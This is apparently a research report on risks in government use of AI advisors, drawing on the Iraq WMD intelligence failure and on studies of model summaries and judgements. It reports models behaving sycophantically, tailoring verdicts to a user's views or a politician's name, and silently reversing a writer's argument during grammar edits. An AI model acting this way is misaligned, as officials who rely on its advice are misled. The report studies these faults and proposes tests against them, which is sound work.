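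Analysts can also overlook uncertainty when they base one judgement on another. They saw a certain type of tanker truck in satellite images and inferred chemical or biological weapons activity. They then inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons around, and from that concluded that it had recently made more. If each of these three inferences were 80% likely to be right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be only 51%. Both inquiries call this problem layering and criticise the agencies for not carrying the uncertainty forward.

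The president's daily briefing made things worse. Its short articles left little room to express doubt, and a steady run of them looked like accumulating evidence even when they all came from one source. The WMD Commission adds that when one senior reader kept asking about a topic, the answers often went out as new articles, which could make the topic look more important to the other readers.

### Did politicians bend the advice?

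The Senate committee found no evidence in 2004 that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements, and the WMD Commission agreed a year later. Both relied largely on asking analysts, who had good reason not to admit changing their judgements under pressure and may not have noticed doing so. The commission also described a climate in which some analysts felt that doubts would be unwelcome. One Energy Department analyst said that his department did not want to contradict the nuclear claim just before a war. The problem extended beyond work on Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the CIA's weapons analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across its analytic directorate.

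Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer who oversaw the public paper, thought this kind of influence mattered a great deal. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the Bush administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that knowing which answers their readers would like can sway analysts. The political scientist Joshua Rovner goes further in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), arguing that leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy have a strong motive to press their agencies for support, and that this happened in 2002.

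The timing gives this argument some support, since the White House asked for the public paper in May, four months before anyone requested the estimate. Prados concludes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that newly available documents tend to support the charge of politicisation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) is more cautious, saying that the sudden change in the agencies' judgements "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

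Robert Jervis, another political scientist, was more sceptical. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he noted that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had such weapons. He thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. The foreign services' agreement is good evidence that American political pressure was not the main cause of the error, but much weaker evidence that the conclusion was reasonable, because the WMD Commission notes that the services had shared a lot of their intelligence without revealing the sources.

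The British inquiries reached similar conclusions about their own government. Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but criticised the government's public dossier for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's 2016 inquiry found that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

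In 2008 the Senate committee compared American politicians' public statements with the intelligence they had at the time. This was more contentious, and the committee split 10 to 5, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Unveils Final Phase II Reports On Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal, 2008). The majority accused the administration of repeatedly misrepresenting the intelligence. But *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Arms Control Association) notes that many general claims about weapons matched what the agencies had reported. The statements about the nuclear programme also had support, but they "didn't convey the disagreements", as an official put it in *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* (Los Angeles Times).

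Political pressure can't explain everything. The agencies began to raise their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office, because of Curveball. During 2002 they also raised their estimate of the chemical stockpile from 10–100 tonnes to 100–500, based on ambiguous satellite images, and a wish to avoid the unwelcome answer may well have played a part in that change. This would not have required an order, because with a war approaching, an analyst who overstated the threat took a smaller risk than one who understated it.

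### Reforms, and an older failure

Israel's intelligence service failed for a different reason in 1973. It had many reports that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war, but, as Graves recounts, it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. Both attacked on Yom Kippur, 6 October. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, treated this assumption, which Israelis call the *conceptzia*, as central to the failure. More sources might not have helped, because analysts would have interpreted their reports under the same assumption.

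Israeli military intelligence responded by creating a small unit to play devil's advocate against the prevailing view. American agencies had similar methods in 2002, but the Senate committee found that nobody used them on Iraq's weapons because nobody saw a need. If analysts use these methods only when they feel unsure, they won't test an assumption they all share.

Congress responded to the Iraq failure with a 2004 law requiring alternative analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. It also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. Another reform requires agencies that collect intelligence to confirm the reliability of any of their sources used in a National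 Intelligence Estimate, which might have kept Curveball's claims out of the estimate on Iraq.

It is hard to say how well the reforms have worked, since most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people rate 64 reports against the directive's criteria. Individual ratings were unreliable, and the paper recommends at least three raters. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use a popular technique for comparing rival hypotheses, and found mixed evidence that it reduced bias and some signs that it increased error.

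Another weakness of devil's advocates is that everyone knows they are playing a part. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people came up with more original ideas when a colleague really disagreed than when one had been told to disagree. Israel still had its devil's advocate unit when Hamas surprised the country on 7 October 2023. The American rules have probably made doubts easier to see in written reports, but there is little evidence that they have made judgements more accurate.

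### What carries over to AI advice

The clearest lesson for AI advice is to count original sources instead of documents. An official might ask an AI advisor for evidence on a policy and receive a think-tank paper, a newspaper article and a parliamentary briefing that all repeat one survey. Asking a second model may not help if it draws on the same survey, and different models can also make the same mistakes. The official also needs to know how much depends on each source. The CIA's division chief had good reason to distrust Curveball but no way to see how many conclusions depended on him.

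Software could track sources better than the intelligence agencies did. The WMD Commission complained in 2005 that the agencies still had no electronic record of which sources each finished paper relied on. An AI advisor that linked every claim to its source, and flagged the affected briefings when a source was withdrawn, would fix that. But one that searched an archive without such links could put a discredited report back into use much faster than the Defense Intelligence Agency did, and in many more briefings.

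An AI summary can also sound more certain than the original without anyone intending it. Officials routinely ask models to shorten text, and phrases such as "we judge" and "we have little specific information" are easy to cut. The official who removed "we" in 2002 was worried about style. To guard against this, a department could list the doubts in the original and check whether each one appears in the summary.

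Advisors can also fit their advice to a reader's wishes without being told to. Analysts in 2002 could tell what their readers expected, and language models have a similar tendency, called sycophancy, to give the answers a user seems to want. A minister who asks ten times for evidence of a threat may collect ten documents and take their number as a sign that the threat is important.

Other parts of the Iraq case don't apply to AI advisors. Curveball wanted asylum and the analysts had careers to protect, motives that are more familiar than a misaligned model's might be. US analysts waited four years to question Curveball, whereas an official can ask a model the same question a hundred times, varying one detail each time to see whether the answer changes.

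The agencies of 2002 had independent experts who could dissent, which a government that relies on AI advisors might lack. The full estimate recorded that the Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory, and why. The department could object because it employed people who understood centrifuges and had studied the tubes for themselves, and it would have had no dissent to record if it had asked the CIA's analysts to draft its view.

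## What do AI summaries and briefings leave out or reframe?

When US officials shortened the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq for the public, they cut doubts and the names of dissenting agencies, and presented opinions as facts. Officials now use language models every day to shorten documents. A summary has to leave out most of its source, so an omission is a fault only if the missing material would have changed the reader's judgement. Ministerial briefings are rarely public, and researchers have mostly looked for such faults in summaries of science, news, parliamentary debates and survey answers.

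### Two accurate summaries of one note

Suppose the welfare minister's fraud software has been through a trial, and her official has this invented note about it:

> The software ran for six months in three city offices and flagged 1,200 claims. Caseworkers found fraud or error in 480 of them. Overpayments fell by 9% in these offices and by 4% in similar offices without the software. The offices stopped 310 people's payments by mistake, mostly for less than two weeks. No rural office took part. The evaluators advised a longer trial before any national decision.

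The official asks for three sentences. One model might write:

> Overpayments fell by 9% in offices that used the software, and caseworkers found fraud or error in 480 of the claims it flagged. Some payments were interrupted, mostly for less than two weeks. The evaluators advised a longer trial.

Another might write:

> Offices using the software stopped 310 people's payments by mistake, and caseworkers found nothing wrong with most of the claims it flagged. Overpayments fell by 9%, but they also fell by 4% in similar offices without it. The evaluators advised a longer trial before any national decision, and no rural office has taken part.

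Every sentence in both summaries is accurate, but the first would probably lead the minister to renew the contract and the second might lead her to drop it. The first omits the 4% fall elsewhere, so she may credit the software with the whole 9% when it probably caused little more than half of that. It gives the 480 correct flags without the 720 wrong ones, and calls mistakes "interruptions". It also omits the words "before any national decision", which makes the evaluators' main warning sound like routine advice. The second summary steers her too, by opening with the mistakes, which a busy reader will remember best, and leaving out that most of them lasted less than two weeks.

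### Lost caveats

A model could go further and write that "the software reduces overpayments", which turns the result of one trial into a general rule. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without numbers, stated a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action.

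Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When researchers asked only for summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote broad conclusions for 31 of the abstracts, DeepSeek for 46, ChatGPT-4o for 65 and Llama 3.3 for 89. One abstract reported that a procedure for blocked blood vessels "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had run out of conventional options. DeepSeek's summary made the stronger claim that it was "a safe and effective treatment option".

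Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse. When the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled overall. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds by 76%, but many chat products don't let users change that setting.

Human experts overgeneralized much less than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for a doctors' digest. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles, and the models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. However, the specialists were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have drawn broader conclusions than they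 did.

Some of these changes are minor. In the paper's detailed counts for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed the past tense to the present, so tense may explain much of the effect. Writing that coffee "does not" cause a problem when the trial found that it "did not" is a smaller fault than dropping the dose or the age of the patients. Newer models have since replaced all ten that the study tested, but a department shouldn't assume that an upgrade fixes the problem, because most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones.

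### Whose speeches disappear

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tests whether AI summaries of long debates cover every speaker. The study used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, and had five models summarise each debate. A separate model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said, using only the summary. The researchers scored each reconstruction against the original speech from 0 to 1, where 0 means that nothing of the speech survived. Human annotators checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

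Most of the models gave less coverage to the middle of the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers, while two small open-weight models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones and often left out those in the middle entirely. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this.

The researchers had more success with hierarchical summarising. The model first summarises each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then summarises all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally combines these summaries into one text. The table shows the average scores implied by the regression that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to their results.

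| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Working in stages narrowed the gaps, though for the two larger models this was partly because the first speaker did worse. GPT-5 had little of the problem to begin with, but the paper's abstract omits this exception and reports that speeches in the middle fared worse across all models.

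Some of the preference for early speakers may be reasonable, because debates in the European Parliament usually open with the member responsible for the report and the main speakers for the party groups. The study had no human summaries for comparison, so it is unclear how much attention a clerk would give to the twentieth speaker. But GPT-5's results suggest a model can cover the middle of a debate far better than most of the other models did.

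After allowing for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models' summaries represented speeches by left-of-centre parties more completely, as did Phi-4's when it worked in stages. The models left out more of the other parties' views but did not misstate them more often. This may not be a purely political preference, because the analysis did not allow for how clear or concrete each speech was. Speakers of less widely used languages were also represented less well, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, and working in stages mostly did not fix this.

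### Rare views in public consultations

Consultations pose a similar problem, but with thousands of short answers instead of a few dozen speeches. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing Americans' written opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most others'. They scored how well the summaries represented each opinion, using a model they had trained on 3,600 sets of human ratings.

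People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI, while the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as one linking tariffs to public conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

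The scores are rough, because the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, though for the best general-purpose model the correlation was only about 0.20. A summary can also fairly give less space to a view that fewer people hold. But governments consult partly to hear objections they haven't thought of, and one good objection can be reason enough to drop a policy, however few people raise it.

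Early in 2024, Amazon tested Meta's Llama 2 for Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, on summarizing five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five ASIC staff scored the model's summaries and human ones without knowing that any came from AI. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries got 81% of the available points and the model's got 47%. The assessors complained that the model missed key points and made strange choices about what to highlight. ASIC's chair called the model's summaries bland but not misleading, although Amazon's draft report found some of them misleading. The result is dated, since the model was weak by later standards and the testers spent only a week adjusting it.

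*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a more useful test of Consult, the UK tool that sorts consultation responses into themes. Six Scottish officials checked every label it gave to responses about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They left the labels on 60% of the responses unchanged. On the rest, they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so by their judgement the tool missed a theme about twice as often as it wrongly assigned one.

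The tool and the officials differed most on reasons that were not on the agreed list of themes. The tool marked 47 responses as containing such a reason, and the officials marked 793. In about a third of the cases where officials added this label, the tool had recorded that the respondent gave no clear reason. The tool had condensed a longer list of themes before the officials edited the result, and they later felt that the longer list would have covered most of these responses. The Incubator for AI describes a later version of the process in which policy teams choose from the longer list.

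Makinson and colleagues argue that the differences hardly matter, because policy depends on the ranking of themes and the rankings were nearly identical. Most themes did move less than one place on average, but in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. In the question chosen as an illustration, the evaluation reports that the top three themes "remain unchanged", but the first and second had swapped places. The tool counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, while the officials counted 250 and 329. An official who read only that sentence of the evaluation would not learn that the most common theme had changed.

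Human reviewers also disagree, and in an earlier test of Consult, two of them chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. Together with the scores from the water review, this suggests that Consult sorts responses about as well as a person does on average. But it may miss the same kinds of reason in every consultation, whereas different reviewers tend to miss different ones.

The UK's Department for Transport has a similar tool that searches separately for rare themes, or "golden insights", according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool v1.0 evaluation*. Highways Magazine reports that the tool, without human help, found about 75% of the themes people had found. The department estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost and time of handling a medium-sized consultation, so it can afford to have someone look for the themes the tool missed.

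### Changed tone and changed conclusions

A model can also keep the facts but change how they sound. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles by 27 systems. In one example, a person wrote that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can be true, but the model's wording also steers how readers feel about the news.

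Three other models judged whether each summary framed its story like this, and the researchers corrected the totals using 320 summaries labelled by experts. People framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 often framed a higher share than people did in both categories, and nearly all of them did so on politics. Most of the 27 systems are old, some as old as GPT-2. The human figures may stay useful for longer, because they show that a professional journalist's summary is hardly a neutral standard.

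*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries changed the overall sentiment of their source in 21.86% of cases. The study tested four small or old models on 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Almost none of the news summaries switched between positive and negative. The changes were mostly between neutral and negative, in both directions, so a minister would face something closer to noise than a consistent slant. In 5.94% of cases, the summary matched the beginning of the source noticeably better than the middle.

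Officials often write a draft themselves and ask a model only to tidy it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of editing on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. When the students revised their own essays, the meaning shifted slightly and in various directions. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, changed the meaning more, and all of them moved the essays towards supporting self-driving cars.

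This happened even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the argument, and dropped the "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed conclusions, but they support this more with examples than with a count. An official could easily miss such a change in a paper she believed she had finished.

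The same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a model. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without one. But people chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. People who used it only to look things up or get advice wrote essays much like those of people without one. An official who wants to keep her own argument might therefore use a model for searching and do the drafting herself.

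Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of the same papers at a large machine-learning conference. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, and put less weight on a paper's clarity and importance and more on whether others could reproduce its results. If government departments used models to assess grant applications or policy proposals, their standards might change in a similar way without anyone deciding to change them.

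### Why fact-checking misses omissions

Fact-checkers usually take a summary one sentence at a time and look for support in the source. This catches invented claims but misses omissions, such as an audit the summary never mentions, because there is no sentence to check. To find an omission, someone has to start from the source and check that the summary includes every point that could change the decision, not only the doubts. Checking the note on the fraud software this way would show that the first summary doesn't mention the 4% comparison or the absence of rural offices.

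Common automatic scores have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate in which John wants the office to buy doughnuts, Paul objects and Ringo prefers pastries. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, a summary that left Ringo out scored 0.71, while a fair paraphrase that included everyone scored 0.62. When they scored each speaker separately, the paraphrase scored higher, 0.56 to 0.51.

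Departments can run other tests before they adopt a model. They can shuffle the documents and request a new summary, while keeping the named reader the same, since changing the reader can also change the answer. If the new summary includes different points, the model is selecting partly by position. They can also insert a decisive caveat in the middle of a long report and see how often the summary includes it. These tests matter because models change quickly, and the newest ones in the experiments above date from 2025. GPT-5's results in the European Parliament study also show how much a fault can vary between models.

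Checking for omissions takes up time that the tools are meant to save. The UK government announced in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted the responses. It plans a full rollout across government in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). Officials could label a random sample of responses without seeing the tool's answers, which would show how much it misses overall. But an objection raised by one respondent in 500 has only a 45% chance of appearing in a sample of 300, even though about 100 people would have raised it in a consultation of 50,000. Officials should also read the responses that the tool marks as giving no clear reason, because many of the unlisted reasons in Scotland turned up there.

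## Does the advice change with who asks and which model answers?

Officials also ask models for judgements, such as which option the evidence supports or how strong an argument is. An official often has no source to check a judgement against, as she would with a summary. But she can test the judgement by asking again after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the politician who will read the answer.

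### One question, two political offices

AlgorithmWatch tried this in its study of official chatbot use. In its prompt, an imaginary policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament asked a model to answer two emails about AI regulation. One was from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, which supported strong rules and feared that large firms would otherwise entrench their power. The other was from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU, which worried that sweeping rules would raise costs and keep new firms out. Both offices said they wanted to be evidence-based and asked what the evidence most strongly supported.

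The model's answer to Esken's office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and its answer to Merz's office was that the evidence favoured caution about regulation. It gave both answers with medium confidence.

Advisors can reasonably recommend different policies to people with different aims. But the analyst had asked which position had better support overall, and that answer shouldn't depend on the reader.

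The prompt invited tailoring by telling the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". Each email also stated the office's own view, so the test can't show whether the model responded to the politician's name or to the opinion. AlgorithmWatch says its tests were small and the pattern was not universal. Similar changes sometimes had no effect, and sometimes the chatbot pointed out that the user wanted support for an assumption. The prompt was fairly realistic, though, since some official guidance advises civil servants to tell the model who a briefing is for.

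### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy comes at least partly from how developers train models on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from their rankings to score new answers during training, as Timoneda explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which Sharma and colleagues found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic and that human raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's views.

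A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose they choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but unwelcome one 55% of the time. In a standard version of the method, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by (0.55/0.45)^(1/β), where β sets how strongly the model must stay close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 7.4. A model that used to give each answer half the time would then give the agreeable one 88% of the time.

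Training on feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found sycophancy in models that had not yet had this training, although another analyst could not reproduce the result on OpenAI's models. It also describes experiments in which simply stating an opinion reliably triggered sycophancy, while claiming to be an expert made almost no difference. Models also accepted an objection more often when it came in a follow-up message than when they saw both positions at once. An official who doubts an answer should therefore start a new conversation and ask the model to compare the two positions, rather than argue with it in a follow-up message.

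### How current assistants treat different users

Timoneda tested six assistants available in July 2026 in 7,500 scripted conversations. Each simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political view in small talk, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. Two of the six, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also judged the answers, scoring those on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The main results held when Timoneda used either judge's scores alone. An answer that set out both sides without choosing counted as a refusal. The table shows four of the assistants, with the lowest and highest average scores for their answers to any group of users.

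| Assistant | Refusals | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, compared with about 3% for everyone else. When the assistants did answer, they tended to move towards the user's view.

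The models were much steadier on questions with a settled answer. Five of the six held firm on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed. All six readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so they can tailor their answers even though they showed restraint on abortion. Most questions in a minister's papers are contested but obscure, such as whether to renew a software contract. Developers have less reason to write rules for these than for abortion, so models may tailor their answers more freely.

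### When the source's name changes the verdict

Another AlgorithmWatch test kept the user the same and changed the name attached to an argument. A model rated a short argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the text to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research body, and 0.58 when it named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation for the rating was that the foundation's record made such a stance "highly implausible".

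*Epistemic Constitutionalism*, a separate paper by one of the study's authors (Loi, 2026), describes the full run. Claude Sonnet 4, the model tested, rated the argument 0.72 when no source was named. Naming the foundation therefore lowered the rating by 0.14, and naming the institute raised it by 0.06. However, the model gave all its ratings in one conversation, so its earlier answers may have affected later ones.

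People often reason the other way and give an argument more credit when it comes from someone who would normally oppose it. Suppose a pro-nuclear group would endorse 90% of strong arguments for nuclear power and 80% of weak ones, while an anti-nuclear group would endorse 10% of the strong ones and 1% of the weak ones. An endorsement from the pro-nuclear group multiplies the odds that the argument is strong by only 1.125, while one from the anti-nuclear group multiplies them by 10. Calvert's case for listening to a biased advisor relies on the same reasoning.

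This rule only works if the source really made the argument, but here the researchers had made up the attribution. The model was right to rate the attribution as implausible, but it should not have lowered its rating of the argument, which had not changed. Loi thinks the model combined several questions into one score, including whether the source would say this and whether the argument was good. He suggests that models may learn from human writing that consistency usually goes with credibility, without learning when a surprising statement deserves more trust. The model's outputs can't confirm this explanation. A more useful answer would have rated the argument on its merits and separately warned the official to check the quotation.

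The models were inconsistent about this. When Loi attributed an argument for loosening Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal strictness, Claude Sonnet 4's rating rose from 0.65 to 0.75, and its explanation included his supposed change of mind as a reason. The ratings didn't change in eight of the 26 runs. In October 2026 Loi withdrew several stronger claims from an earlier version of the paper, including its estimates of the size of the effect.

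He also reports a larger, preregistered study, which collected each rating in a separate request. In one comparison, GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument 0.74 when attributed to CODEPINK and 0.72 when attributed to College Republicans. A general bias against CODEPINK can't explain this, because the name mattered for only one of the arguments. The study didn't test the arguments without a named source, so it can't show whether one name lowered the rating or the other raised it.

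In some settings, the stated source of an answer or opinion has little effect on how models judge it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own, and they corrected all the wrong answers regardless of the label. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that the attributed source of a moral view had much less effect on five newer models than on three older ones. But in *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), Gemini rated otherwise identical policies much lower when certain foreign actors supported them, even when the subject was economic. A foreign ministry that asks a model to compare proposals from several governments could easily run into this problem.

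### Measuring a political slant

Models can also lean one way when the prompt reveals nothing about the user. Timoneda cites a 2026 study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, an online political questionnaire. He also cites Barmettler (2026), who found that most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. The referendums are probably the better guide for a ministry, because they concern specific proposals instead of general attitudes.

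Researchers also disagree about whether a single score means much. Models can answer differently in open conversation than on a multiple-choice form, and an instruction to play a certain character can determine the result. Very different models can also have the same average. One that refuses every question, one that gives everybody a balanced answer and one that agrees with everybody could all score 5 out of 10.

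Measuring a model's slant doesn't show how far it will move its readers. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six models, while a control group discussed travel. The models' effects on people's views did not differ significantly overall. Views tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens heard from experts and discussed the issues with each other. This is some evidence against the fear that each model pushes people towards its own politics. However, the conversations with models did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, as the polls had. The participants were also members of the public having a discussion, and an official who wants a quick recommendation may be easier to sway.

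### Advice on using force

Models differ more on foreign policy. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They inserted different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country disputes a border treaty and must either accept it or send troops into the area.

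When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more cautious. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models in a later comparison gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The models differed less on other subjects, and their differences on intervening abroad were not statistically significant.

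Jensen and colleagues stress that these scenarios have no correct answers. Advice can reasonably vary between countries with different armies and allies, and a cautious model is not necessarily a better advisor. But the results show that a ministry's choice of supplier can affect how aggressive the advice it receives is. The options a model is given can also affect its advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had two options, but mostly recommended a threat when that was offered as a middle option.

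The researchers tested these models only in English, and newer ones have replaced them all. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) ran geopolitical simulations in English and Turkish. Switching to Turkish made Llama-4 much more coercive and Gemini 3.1 Pro much less so, and had no significant effect on GPT-4o. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. A government should therefore test a model in the language its officials use. It could copy the method in *Poli-Bias* (2026), which describes a conflict, swaps only the country names, and asks the model to classify the action legally, judge its severity and defend each side.

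### What a government can change

A model's advice depends on its training data, its developer's choices and the user's wording. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the differences between countries could come from the training data. A government that buys a commercial model can't change that data, so it can only test several models and choose one, or train its own.

Developers choose the instructions for raters, the written rules on political questions and any filters added later. These choices can help. When researchers tested five models in a wargame, the only one without feedback training escalated the most, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Sycophancy may therefore be a side effect of training that also makes models less aggressive, though a single model is weak evidence. A government can ask a provider to disclose its rules and to keep a tested version available.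 It should also repeat its tests after each update, because answers can change between versions. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only the conservatives.

The wording of a question is the easiest thing to change, and it can matter a great deal. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote legal, medical and moral dilemmas without changing the facts, and three small open-weight models reversed their decisions 28.6% of the time on average. When the new wording stressed values that favoured the option a model had rejected, the average ranged from 36% to 47%. However, plain paraphrases also reversed 18% to 22% of decisions, so much of the effect was general instability. The researchers also tried existing remedies, including special instructions in the prompt, but these made the problem worse.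 Telling a model to be objective is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

An official can ask what the evidence shows before she mentions anything that might sway the model, such as the minister, the party or the preferred policy, and request advice for that minister afterwards. She can also ask the question in two or three ways, including one that assumes the opposite view, and tell the minister if the answers differ. AlgorithmWatch recommends trying several prompts.

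Removing the names of sources every time would be a mistake. Loi points out that names matter when a reader can't check a claim directly. A vendor's report on its own fraud software deserves more suspicion than an auditor's, and a model can't account for this if the name is removed. The official could ask for two judgements, one of the reasoning with the name removed and one of whether the source is reliable and really made the claim.

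### Do human advisors do the same?

Human advisors also tailor what they say. The analysts who wrote about Iraq's weapons in 2002 knew what their readers expected, and a civil servant who wants promotion has a reason to please a minister. People also respond to the name attached to a statement. Loi cites an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless sayings when they thought a politician from their own party had said them. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a model playing Spanish voters judged identical posts differently depending on which party leader's name they carried, much as research on people would predict.

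Tailoring by a model may be harder to notice, though. If a civil servant told two offices opposite things about the same evidence, the offices might compare what she had said, and her reputation would suffer. Chatbot users, as Timoneda points out, see only their own conversations. Each office could sincerely tell parliament that an AI had reviewed the evidence and supported its position.

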